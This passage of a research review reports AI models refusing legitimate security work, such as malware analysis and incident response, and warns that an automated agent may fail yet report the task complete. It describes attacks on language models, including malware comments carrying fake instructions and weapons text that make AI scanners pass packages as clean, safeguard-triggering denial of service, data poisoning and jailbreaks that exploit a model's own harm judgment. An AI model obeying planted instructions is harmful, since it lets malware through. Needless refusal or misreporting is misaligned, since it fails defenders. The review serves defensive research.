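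Some of those gains may reflect a general loss of ability. After training, Mistral-7B gave better answers than a reference model in only 16% of comparisons, down from 91%. A model that answers badly will also give fewer usable answers to harmful requests. But the jailbreaks also became less effective on models that lost less ability, such as Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 91% to 77%.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, also compared defended models with undefended ones. None of the adversarial training methods they tested raised the success of any of five attacks. But the strongest attack, inpainting, still worked on 88% of requests to Llama3-8B after continuous adversarial training, down from 98%. Inpainting starts from a harmful answer and uses another language model to generate natural prompts that would lead to it.

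Hu and colleagues attribute this weakness to the training data. Adversarial training prepares a model for the most damaging small changes to prompts it has seen, but a few hundred or thousand prompts cover very little of the language. A request that is translated or put in the past tense can fall outside that range without any optimization. This is a good explanation for why training may not protect against an attack the model wasn't trained on, but it doesn't explain why such an attack would work better after training, as AutoDAN did on the largest Qwen model.

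These three language-model papers measured jailbreaks and usefulness, but not membership inference or poisoning, so they don't show whether the privacy and backdoor side effects found in image classifiers also occur in language models.

### Training against several attacks at once

One obvious solution is to train against more attacks. Tramèr and Boneh trained image models either on the most damaging attack for each image or on all of the attacks. Both methods usually gave better overall protection than training against one attack. However, the resulting models' error rate on a given attack was typically 5 to 10 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only against that attack. Training time also grew in proportion to the number of attacks.

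On MNIST, a model trained against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes seemed robust at first but got only about half of the images right under stronger tests. It had learned to make its error nearly flat around each image, so the search procedure used in training had no direction to follow, but attacks that didn't need one still worked. Combining attacks also reduced accuracy. A model trained against both ℓ∞ changes and rotations was right 83.8% of the time when the attacker had to choose one, and 62.6% when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

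*MixAT* trains language models on persuasion prompts combined with small changes to the prompts' internal representation. On Qwen2.5-32B, where persuasion training alone had made AutoDAN more effective, this lowered AutoDAN's success rate to zero. The share of requests on which at least one attack worked fell from 100% to 7.5%, but the model's compliance with harmless requests also dropped, from 98.8% to 47.2%.

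Adding a small number of GCG attacks to the training of Qwen2.5-14B reduced the share of requests on which any attack worked from 15% to 5%. It also raised the estimated training cost from $30 to $243. A company could easily afford $243, but the eightfold increase came from adding just one type of attack to the training of a small model.

Training a model on more attacks can still leave it vulnerable to ones that weren't included. When Hu and colleagues tested a Llama3-8B model trained with *MixAT* plus GCG, inpainting worked on 77% of requests. Their own method, which trains on prompts that a language model generates from harmful answers and adds small internal changes, reduced that to 32%, and at least one of the five attacks worked on 36% of requests. Without the internal changes, inpainting worked on only 23%, but an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt worked 88% of the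 time.

The 32% figure probably overstates how well the method would handle a new attack, because the training prompts and the inpainting attack come from the same technique. The model also became less helpful, with its score for answering harmless requests falling from 0.66 to 0.46.

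## How do attackers exploit a model's refusals?

Attackers mostly exploit refusals by planting text that triggers them in material that a model has to process for someone else. Refusals are meant to deny an answer to a person who makes a harmful request. But some programs need a model's answer to do a job, such as checking software for malware, and an attacker who can make the model refuse can stop that job. The clearest real case is the Hades malware mentioned earlier, which appeared in June 2026.

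### The Hades packages

Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are bundles of ready-made code on public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. An attacker who gets malicious code into a version of a package can run it on the computers of people who install that version.

SC Media reported that in early June 2026 the security company Socket found 37 malicious files across 19 PyPI packages, and soon afterwards 23 more malicious package versions. Some were new versions of real tools for biological research. Others had names similar to those of popular packages, to catch people who mistyped them. The malware stole access keys and other credentials from developers' machines and from the servers that build their software. This campaign, called Hades, was one wave of the Shai-Hulud attacks, which had reached 473 package files on PyPI and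 npm since June 1.

The malicious script opened with a long comment, which had no effect on the malware because computers skip comments when they run code. The comment combined fake instructions for an AI system with a request for help making biological and nuclear weapons. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Socket's view that the attacker probably wrote the comment for scanners that pass the start of a file to a language model without marking the text as untrusted.

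StepSecurity read the text differently, as an order to ignore the code below and report the package as clean. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* agrees, and lists a safety refusal as another way for an AI scanner to fail. The two readings are compatible, since Socket also found fake instructions. The attacker could gain either way, because a model that obeys the instructions reports the package as clean and one that refuses may return no verdict.

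At least one other group has tried this. In September 2026, ESET's *GuardBreaker* described a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contained a decoy request about nuclear weapons, and the code downloaded a program that delivers further malware. No one has published a count of the scanners that either attack defeated.

### How a refusal becomes a missed detection

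The attack works in five steps:

1. An attacker publishes a malicious package, and an automated scanner downloads it.
2. The scanner sends a language model its instructions, followed by the contents of the file. The model receives both as one continuous text and can't reliably tell where the instructions end.
3. The weapons text triggers a refusal. This can come from the model itself or from a guardrail, a filter that can replace the model's answer.
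4. The scanner receives a refusal, which contains no findings about the code.
5. The scanner treats "no findings" as "nothing wrong" and lets the package through.

Whether a refused file passes depends on how the developer wrote the scanner. Suppose the model refuses to analyze a share *r* of malicious files and catches a share *d* of the rest. If refused files pass, the scanner catches (1 − *r*)*d* of all malicious files. With invented figures of *d* = 90% and *r* = 1%, that is 89.1%, which is so close to 90% that the developer might never notice the problem in ordinary use. But an attacker who can trigger refusals raises *r* to nearly 100% for their own files, and the scanner then catches almost none of them.

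If the scanner instead sends every refused file to a second check that catches a share *h* of the malicious ones, the scanner catches (1 − *r*)*d* + *rh* overall. Forcing a refusal then helps the attacker only if the second check catches a smaller share than the model does.

### JFrog's test of one file

*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) reports a test by the software security company JFrog. JFrog gave several models a file from npm that belonged to the same series of attacks as the Hades packages on PyPI and, like them, opened with text about weapons. It tested the models through chatbots, through APIs (the interfaces that other programs use), inside a coding agent and on a local computer.

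Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every mode. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but a guardrail blocked Gemini's answer through the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and pointed out both the malicious code and the planted text.

The blocked models may have been as good at recognizing malware as the others. Cohen watched some of the blocked answers as they appeared and saw the model identify the suspicious code, and even the planted text, before the guardrail replaced the whole answer with a refusal. The two Gemini results also suggest that the software around a model can matter more than the model.

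The results come from a single file and particular configurations in June 2026, which the companies may have changed since. Cohen doesn't give the number of repeat runs or describe a run with the weapons text removed. Without that control, readers can't rule out that the malware itself triggered the guardrail.

An earlier experiment suggests this could happen. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) tested whether misleading content in a program would disrupt Claude Opus 4.6 as it untangled the code. Inert text, including strings about weapons of mass destruction, had no effect. In all seven tests, the model dismissed it as dead code or attempted manipulation. But when the program contained readable functions that worked like malware, the model refused all three times, as did the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

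However, Opus 4.6 fully analyzed similar malware that was hard to read. JFrog's sample was also hard to read, so the weapons text is still the more likely trigger in that case. The difference between the two tests may come from the guardrails, the wording of the planted text or the task.

A larger study, *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), also found uneven results. It examined 84 malware samples from four families that contain text aimed at AI analysis. The best techniques moved the result in the attacker's favor in about 35% of test runs. That figure covers every kind of manipulation, including false claims that the code is safe, so it isn't a refusal rate.

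### Malformed answers

A scanner can also fail to get a verdict when the model answers in the wrong format. Cloudflare (2026), which runs a large network for delivering websites, found evidence of this in an April study of a different attack. Its researchers took 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive and added comments falsely claiming that the code was safe. The comments weren't meant to trigger refusals. Seven models judged the scripts with and without the comments, over a total of 18,400 calls.

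When a script contained 1,000 or more comments, two of the three most capable models sometimes returned garbled text or a refusal instead of the required verdict. Cloudflare doesn't say how often this happened. It also excluded malformed answers when it analyzed how the proportion of comments affected detection, so the 98.9% detection rate for scripts that were more than half comments counts only valid answers. A scanner that treats invalid answers as "clean" would catch fewer of these scripts, but the published figures don't show how many fewer.

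The study probably wouldn't have captured the problem JFrog found, because Cloudflare ran the models on its own systems. Cloudflare notes that outside providers often process requests and answers further. Guardrails are one example.

### Blocking other people's requests

Attackers can also use refusals to cut someone off from an AI service. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, which first appeared in October 2024, measured how well this worked on the safeguards of the time. In its main threat model, the attacker can't tamper with the server but can add text to the template that a victim's software uses for every request. The attacker could do this through a software bug or by getting the victim to adopt a malicious template.

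The researchers used an automated search to find short texts that trigger a safeguard without looking obviously harmful. They added these texts to harmless questions about math, programming and other subjects. Some attacks used the safeguard's weights, and others used only its replies. Llama Guard is a series of models from Meta that label conversations as safe or unsafe, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o themselves refuse requests.

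| Safeguard | Attacker's access | Blocked, text at the end | Blocked, text at a random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Weights | 96.3% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Weights | 97.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Weights | 98.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Replies only | 85.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Replies only | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Replies only | 15.5% | 12.0% |

Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to trigger. They may have become more sensitive to harmful phrases, but their base models also changed, so the cause is unclear.

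The attack was much weaker on GPT-4o, where text that blocked 98.8% of requests on Llama Guard 3 blocked 0.7%. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o's reasoning, but that explanation is doubtful because GPT-4o doesn't produce a separate chain of reasoning before it answers.

In another threat model, the attacker poisons the data a developer uses to fine-tune a model. After training on 20 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of harmless requests that contained a trigger phrase, and GPT-4o refused 12.5%.

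The researchers also tried two existing jailbreak defenses as a remedy. Both reduced the number of harmless requests that Llama Guard and the other open safeguards blocked, but the safeguards then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests.

Someone who can edit a victim's template could disrupt the service in many other ways. Triggering a safeguard is useful mainly because the victim may not notice the cause. A malware scanner is more exposed because the attacker writes the file that the scanner has to read.

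Attackers can also target AI agents that read web pages or documents from strangers. *From Shield to Target* (2026) shows that content planted there can make an agent's guardrail reason at great length. The guardrails produced 13 to 63 times as much text as usual, and in complete systems the delay grew by a factor of up to 148. If a system lets actions through when its guardrail runs out of time or computing power, this overload also bypasses the guardrail. If the system stops instead, the attacker has blocked the agent's work. Scanner developers face the same choice when a model refuses to answer.

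### Refusals that hinder defenders

Refusals can help attackers even when nobody plants anything to trigger them. People who defend computer systems have to discuss malware and break-ins, so their questions can look like an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate prompts from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers.

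The models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. Refusals were most common for some of the most urgent work:

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

These rates include both vague answers and outright refusals, which the researchers identified by matching phrases in the text. All three models date from 2024, so current models may have quite different rates.

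Models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. They also refused 21.8% of prompts in which the user said the work was authorized, compared with 11.6% of those without such a claim. Models may have learned to associate these claims with jailbreaks, which often include false ones.

The evidence that these claims cause refusals is weaker than it appears. Students may have mentioned authorization mainly when they were asking for something sensitive. To address this, the researchers removed the claims from refused prompts and asked again, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But if they retried only refused prompts, the rate could have fallen by chance and could not have risen. The paper's most striking figure is a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both a security term and a claim of authorization, but the other published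 rates imply that this group contained only about ten prompts.

These refusals make a model less useful, which isn't a regression, but they still matter to security because attackers can use models without safeguards, while many defenders can't. A person can reword a refused question or do the work by hand, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated agent may fail and still report the task as complete. Defenses that make a model refuse harmless requests more often, as some circuit breakers do, could make this worse.

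Security companies report similar trouble with newer models. Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty*, from August 2026, argues that guardrails have become more restrictive as models have improved at cyber work. *The story behind the intelligence*, also from Cisco Talos, describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a breach of its systems in July. The company's main cloud model refused to analyze the forensic data, which delayed the response.

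### Limiting the damage

Ordinary malware detection doesn't depend on whether a language model answers. Socket's researchers stressed that fixed rules and checks on a program's behavior still worked against Hades. JFrog's sample was suspicious partly because it ran code automatically during installation, although the package was supposed to contain only type definitions. Attackers also uploaded some of the Hades packages in a way that was unusual for Python software. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* reports that the company quarantined six of the packages within 30 minutes of publication.

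Cloudflare recommends removing comments before a model reads the code. That would have removed the planted text from the Hades script, though an attacker could put similar text outside the comments. Cohen also recommends clearly marking the file as data. This should make a model less likely to obey planted instructions, but it may not help with a guardrail that reacts to the whole input.

The more general fix is to change what happens after a refusal. Cohen and Zscaler both advise sending a refused file to another check and never counting it as clean. This closes the gap, but Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* points out that human review takes time, which an attacker can use to finish the attack. An attacker could also overwhelm the reviewers by submitting many files that trigger refusals. Testing the model alone would miss both problems because they depend on the rest of the pipeline.

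Planted text can also expose an attack. Fetterman notes that the text must be plain for a model to read it, so a scanner can search for it too. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* similarly treats a guardrail's reaction as a signal that defenders can investigate. A refusal doesn't prove that a package is malware, though, since a real biology package might well mention dangerous pathogens.

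AI companies have started to make exceptions for some defenders. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* describes programs at Anthropic and OpenAI that reduce refusals for approved security work, including malware analysis. These programs should help with the kind of refusal Campbell and colleagues studied, but it's less clear that they would help with Hades, where the trigger was text about weapons rather than the security work itself.

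Cohen still considers a refusal usually right in a chat window, where the model might otherwise walk a stranger through live malware. Hugging Face also said that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models, according to Cyber Security News. A provider often can't tell from a prompt alone whether someone is investigating malicious code or improving it. Cisco Talos wants security teams to set their own guardrails, but providers would first have to establish who the customer is.

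## Does a model that recognizes harm better become easier to jailbreak?

A model that recognizes harm better can become easier to jailbreak, at least by attacks that use the model's own judgment of harm. When researchers trained four small models to recognize harmful content better, one such attack became more successful on all four, though the increase was modest on most. Neither the evidence nor the mathematics supports the stronger claim that better alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) always makes a model more vulnerable.

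*Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model needs some ability to tell harmful text from harmless text to refuse harmful requests. The same ability amounts to knowledge of what a harmful answer looks like. The paper's Posterior Attack presents a harmful request as part of a task about judging safety, so that this knowledge guides what the model writes. The attack takes a single message and, unlike attacks on the internal direction that carries refusal, doesn't need the model's weights.

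### A correlation across 30 models

Hoang and colleagues tried the attack on 30 open models of up to 35 billion parameters, using 520 harmful requests. They also asked each model to label 596 requests from another test set as harmful or harmless. Models that labeled more requests correctly were easier to attack, with a correlation of 0.80, or 0.83 when the attack used a second set of harmful requests.

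The Llama 2 models and some very small newer ones labeled fewer than 65% of the requests correctly, and the attack almost never worked on them. The recent Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 models often labeled more than 85% correctly, and the attack worked on them more than 80% of the time.

General capability could explain much of this pattern, because a more capable model is better at both judging requests and following the attack's instructions. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) found a correlation of 0.82 between models' general capability and their ability to recognize everyday moral considerations. *Jailbroken* (2023) reports that some complex attacks failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because it couldn't understand them. A more capable model also gives a better answer once an attack succeeds. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) found that jailbreaks cut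 benchmark performance by 33.1% on average for Claude Haiku 4.5, but by only 7.7% for the stronger Opus 4.6.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose general capability correlates with judgment at 0.82, as in the moral test, and with the attack's success at 0.80, a figure invented for this example. Among equally capable models, the correlation between judgment and attack success would then be only about 0.42.

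A target's capability doesn't help every attack. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested over 600 pairs of models, with one model trying to jailbreak the other. More capable targets were harder to jailbreak, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The Posterior Attack, by contrast, relies mostly on the target's own capability and doesn't need a second model to overcome the target.

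Ren and colleagues found that more capable models resisted three other kinds of jailbreak somewhat less well, with correlations of −0.28 to −0.43 between capability and safety scores. Panfilov and colleagues cite this work as agreeing with theirs, but they seem to have misread the sign, because higher scores in Ren and colleagues' tests meant safer models.

Panfilov and colleagues also found that the Llama 2 models were much harder to jailbreak than expected for their capability, which they attribute to heavy safety tuning. This tuning might also explain why, in the 30-model comparison, these models recognize harm poorly but resist jailbreaks well. A model that treats almost everything as harmful will mislabel many harmless requests and refuse most attacks.

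### Newer commercial models

Hoang and colleagues also compared generations of commercial models. The Posterior Attack's success rate rose from 78.7% on GPT-4o to 99.0% on GPT-5 Chat, and from 78.3% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 93.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The success rate of the strongest older attack in the test fell from 94.4% to 57.7% between the same two GPT models, and from 94.0% to 30.4% between the two Claude models.

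The full attack includes general instructions urging the model to comply, which are unrelated to its judgment of harm. Without them, the attack succeeded 93.7% of the time on GPT-4o and 98.7% on GPT-5 Chat, so the increase between the two models shrinks from 20.3 points to 5. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain harmful requests succeeded 82.5% of the time with these instructions alone, while the rest of the attack succeeded 39.0% of the time. The full attack's high success rate on that model is therefore weak evidence that good judgment of harm made it vulnerable.

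### Changing a model's judgment

A better test is to change a model's judgment of harm while keeping its other abilities the same. Hoang and colleagues did this with four models and 4,096 example conversations. To improve a model's judgment, they rewarded it for correctly labeling each answer as harmful or harmless. To worsen its judgment, they gave rewards at random.

| Model | Judgment accuracy: worsened / original / improved | Attack success: worsened / original / improved |
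|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 65.4% / 66.6% / 67.1% | 48.9% / 52.3% / 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.3% / 66.5% / 67.0% | 81.5% / 82.8% / 84.6% |
| Falcon3-7B | 70.6% / 74.3% / 81.5% | 18.1% / 19.6% / 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0% / 79.4% / 81.9% | 24.4% / 81.1% / 90.3% |

All eight changes went in the predicted direction. Scores on math and general knowledge tests moved by less than one percentage point, so a change in general capability can't easily explain the results. If training a model to judge harm counts as a defense, the four increases are regressions.

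The effects vary widely in size, however. Better judgment raised the attack's success by 1.8 to 11.6 points. Worse judgment cut it by 56.7 points on Llama-3.1-8B but by only 1.3 to 3.4 points on the other three models. Llama's judgment also declined the most, by 8.4 points, but Falcon's declined by 3.7 points and the attack's success on it fell by only 1.5. The evidence that worse judgment protects a model therefore comes mostly from Llama.

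Some of the changes in judgment are also tiny. On both Qwen models, the 0.5-point improvement is about three more correct labels out of 596. The paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs, so it's hard to tell how much of the smaller effects is noise.

Judgment clearly isn't the only factor. Qwen2.5-3B was a worse judge than Falcon3-7B, yet the attack worked on it four times as often.

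The training rewarded the models for doing well at a safety-judging task, and the attack takes the form of such a task. The trained models may follow the attack's instructions more readily because they have practiced the task, rather than because they recognize harm better. Training the models to judge something unrelated, such as grammar, in the same format would help separate the two explanations.

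### The formula

Hoang and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of new evidence. For a given harmful request:

- *p* is the probability that the model's reply is harmful when someone simply asks.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the probability that the model flags a harmful reply as unsafe when it acts as a judge.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the probability that it flags a harmless reply.
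- J = TPR/FPR measures how well the model's judgment separates harmful replies from harmless ones. A judge that flags 90% of harmful replies and 9% of harmless ones has a J of 10.
- B is the probability that a reply is harmful, given that the model would flag it.

Bayes' theorem gives

B = TPR × *p* / [TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)].

Dividing B by 1 − B cancels the denominator and leaves the odds:

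B / (1 − B) = J × *p* / (1 − *p*).

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, so taking logarithms gives

logit(B) = logit(*p*) + log J.

Hoang and colleagues call the attack's success rate B. If *p* stays fixed, B rises with J and approaches 100% as the judge becomes perfect. They conclude that an ideally aligned model would be the easiest to exploit.

But alignment training is also meant to lower *p*, and a lower *p* reduces B. These invented figures show how the two effects can combine:

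| Model | *p* | J | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 10 | 17% |
| Better judgment only | 2% | 50 | 51% |
| Better judgment and fewer harmful replies | 0.2% | 50 | 9% |

In the last row, training makes the model a much better judge, but B falls by almost half because J rises fivefold while the odds of a harmful reply fall about tenfold. B rises only if J grows by a larger factor than those odds shrink. A developer can't tell from the formula alone which change will be larger.

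The change in *p* may also have affected the most striking experimental result. In the Llama model with worsened judgment, the success rate of plain harmful requests fell from 2.9% to 1.2%, or from about 15 requests to 6. According to the formula, that drop would have lowered B from 81% to about 64% even if the model's judgment had not changed.

Better alignment does not have to make the attack stronger, because some models that reason about safety before answering resist it well. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the attack worked 98.7% of the time without reasoning and 0.2% at the highest reasoning setting. Hoang and colleagues attribute this resistance to deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall its safety rules and check a request against them.

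Reasoning alone isn't a reliable defense, though. On Qwen 3.6 35B, it raised the attack's success rate from 43.5% to 95.2%. On GPT-5, the attack succeeded 33.7% of the time at the low reasoning setting and around 51.5% at the medium and high settings.

### Does the attack really sample from the posterior?

The formula is correct, but it describes a particular way of choosing replies. A model gives its ordinary replies to a request and then judges each one, and the method keeps only the replies the model flags. B is the share of those flagged replies that are harmful, which is a posterior probability.

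This procedure wouldn't help an attacker much. Suppose *p* is 0.2%, and the model flags 90% of harmful replies and 1.8% of harmless ones. It would flag about 2% of its replies, and 9% of those would be harmful, as in the last row of the table. But the attacker would still have to collect more than 500 replies to find a harmful one. The attack is dangerous only if a prompt can make the model directly write the kind of reply it would flag.

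A prompt might do this, but it might also make the model more willing to comply with any request, and the results for GPT-5 Chat suggest that it does. The model gave no harmful answers when researchers made the 520 requests directly, so its *p* was probably below 0.6%. Even without the general instructions to comply, the attack worked 98.7% of the time. If judgment alone explained the difference, J would have to be at least 13,000, which means wrongly flagging fewer than one harmless reply in 13,000. It's much more likely that the attack prompt raised *p* as well.

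Experiments that removed parts of the attack support the same conclusion. Hoang and colleagues expected each part to raise either *p* or the influence of the model's judgment. But removing one part intended to increase that influence raised the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 33.7% to 60.6%. They acknowledge that their theory motivates the prompt but doesn't determine its exact form, and that interactions with a particular model can matter more than the posterior.

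Research on how language models handle probability gives further reason for doubt. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes that a model's stated probabilities can be treated as a posterior only if they obey the laws of probability. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested whether models' predictions drift as they generate more data. A Bayesian predictor's predictions shouldn't drift on average. The models mostly passed this test on short sequences of simple yes-or-no data but clearly departed from Bayesian behavior on longer ones.

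A model may also be inconsistent about what meets a condition. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) defines a way to measure this by asking a model to produce an answer and then check it. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) ran 3,951 tests of this sort on ten models. In one, Gemini 2.5 wrote an example that was supposed to have certain attributes, then judged that it lacked at least one of them.

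The same check would work on the Posterior Attack. If the attack relies on the model's own judgment of harm, the model should flag most of the answers the attack produces. If the model classified many of them as safe, the attack's success would need another explanation.

### An earlier argument about hidden bad behavior

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, made a related argument three years earlier. They treat a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part:

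P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P is the probability the model gives to any piece of text, P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities given by the bad and good parts, and α is the initial weight of the bad part. A prompt *s* changes these weights. If the bad part is more likely than the good part to produce text like *s*, its odds rise:

new odds of the bad part = [α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(*s*) / P₊(*s*)].

This has the same form as the odds version of the Safety Paradox formula, with α in place of *p* and the evidence from the prompt in place of J.

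Wolf and colleagues assume that each extra sentence typical of the bad part adds more than a fixed amount β, on average, to the logarithm of its odds. They also assume that the bad part behaves badly after any prompt. They score behavior from −1 to +1, and γ is a negative number that the bad part's average score never exceeds. They then prove that some prompt can push the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small positive ε. The length of this prompt, in sentences, is

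(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4].

So if training makes bad behavior rare but not impossible, a long enough prompt can still bring it back. With β fixed, a smaller α means the attacker needs a longer prompt, so alignment helps. Alignment can backfire only if it also makes the bad part easier to distinguish from the good part, which raises β.

For example, suppose training lowers α from about 0.7% to two in a billion and raises β from 1 to 5. Then log(1/α) rises from 5 to 20. If we ignore the two smaller terms, the required prompt shrinks from five sentences to four, even though the bad behavior has become millions of times rarer.

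Wolf and colleagues found a hint of this. Their estimate of β for two behaviors, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, was about five times larger for a Llama 2 chat model than for a model without alignment training. But they couldn't extract the bad part of a real model, so they used a separate model trained to behave badly. They also report that models without alignment training take little effort to provoke. They conjecture that alignment training makes bad behavior easier to trigger, but leave the question open.

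Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, later reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They model longer passages of text instead of single sentences and separate the harmful subject of a request from the way someone asks about it. They prove that jailbreaks are unavoidable if alignment training leaves the harmful answers a model learned earlier among its possible outputs. They also changed the training objective, which made models more resistant on two standard jailbreak tests without making them less useful. Better training can therefore make known jailbreaks fail more often, even if some jailbreak always exists.

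### Comparing an aligned model with its base

The clearest case of alignment giving an attacker usable information involves two models. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, studied what an attacker can learn by comparing an aligned model with its base, the version before safety training. For a request *x* and a reply *y*, the difference

log P_aligned(*y* | *x*) − log P_base(*y* | *x*)

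shows how much the training encouraged or discouraged that reply. If the base model would give a reply once in 100 tries and the aligned model once in 10,000, the difference is about −4.6. The difference therefore works as a safety score, and an attacker can use it in reverse to steer the base model toward replies that the training discouraged.

This creates a new attack surface because the comparison requires the aligned model. The fair baseline is what an attacker could do with the base model alone. Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each, giving the base model malicious instructions each time. As a control, they compared the base model with itself under different instructions. The table shows the average share of harmful replies.

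| Model family | Base model alone | Base compared with itself | Base compared with aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama-2 | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

The aligned model added 5.6 to 10.1 points beyond the control. The attack had the highest rate of harmful replies in 43 of 48 detailed comparisons. These averages include replies to harmless requests, and automated classifiers scored them, so they don't show how useful the harmful replies would be to someone planning a crime.

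Zhou and colleagues also trained a series of models with increasingly strong alignment. Up to a point, the safer the aligned model was, the more harmful the attack's output became. At the strongest levels of alignment, however, the attack tended to produce short replies with little harmful content. Like the Safety Paradox, this effect holds over only part of the range.

The attack also requires both models' probabilities for every possible next word or word fragment, and the models must share a vocabulary. This mostly limits it to open models whose developers have released both versions. Zhou and colleagues did not settle whether the attack could work on closed models whose developers expose only a few of these probabilities. Anyone who can run the attack already has a base model without safety training, so the extra risk comes from publishing the pair. Similarly, comparing a model before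 and after unlearning can reveal what its developer tried to remove.

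## Do circuit breakers and other changes to a model's internal states create weak points?

Activation steering can create weak points. In one study, steering four small models to refuse fewer harmless requests made jailbreaks more effective on all of them. In another, steering toward unrelated traits raised jailbreak success by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. The evidence that circuit breakers create weak points is much weaker. Attackers have beaten them, but the available comparisons with undefended models show that circuit breakers miss some attacks and were poorly tested, not that they make models more vulnerable. Latent adversarial training made one attack slightly more effective on one model, but the difference could be due to chance.

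### How circuit breakers work

Refusal training mostly changes how a model begins its answer. If an attacker gets past the refusal, the internal states that produce harmful text are still there. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) set out to disrupt those states. They reasoned that many different attacks lead to the same kind of harmful answer, so a defense that acts on the answer doesn't need to anticipate the attack.

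The training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful answers. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, along with harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model for reference. If *h* is the original model's internal state at some point in a text, and *h′* is the state of the model in training at the same point, the two parts of the loss are:

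rerouting loss = max(0, cos(*h*, *h′*)), on the circuit breaker set

retain loss = ‖*h* − *h′*‖, on the retain set.

The cosine compares the directions of two lists of numbers. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Before training, the two models are identical, so the cosine is 1. Training pushes it toward 0, where the model usually can't continue the harmful answer. Because of the "max", lowering the cosine below 0 doesn't reduce the loss any further. The retain loss is the distance between the two states, so it penalizes any change in how the model processes harmless text.

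Training starts with almost all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with equal weight on the rerouting and retain losses. At step *t* of *T*, the rerouting loss has a weight of α(1 − *t*/2*T*) and the retain loss a weight of α*t*/2*T*, where α is a constant.

Circuit breaker training is harder to apply to a model that already refuses harmful requests, because the model rarely enters the internal states that the training needs to disrupt. Zou and colleagues solved this by removing the requests from the circuit breaker set and keeping only the harmful answers. For Llama 3, they also added refusals to the retain set to preserve the model's existing refusals.

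They tested plain harmful requests and nine attacks, with and without circuit breakers. The table shows some of the success rates on Llama-3-8B.

| Attack | Undefended | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Attacker supplies the start of the answer | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Attacker alters the input embeddings | 80.4% | 9.6% |
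| Attacker alters the internal states | 91.2% | 8.7% |

The average over all ten tests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and on a Mistral model from 76.7% to 9.8%. None of the ten rates rose on either model, and scores on general ability tests dropped by less than 1%. The researchers had used some examples from the same benchmark to choose the training settings, so the attacks weren't entirely new. Even so, these are large improvements over a proper baseline.

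The protection depended on the training data. Zou and colleagues trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm. Each model best resisted the category it was trained on, and training on narrow categories such as cybercrime gave less protection against the others.

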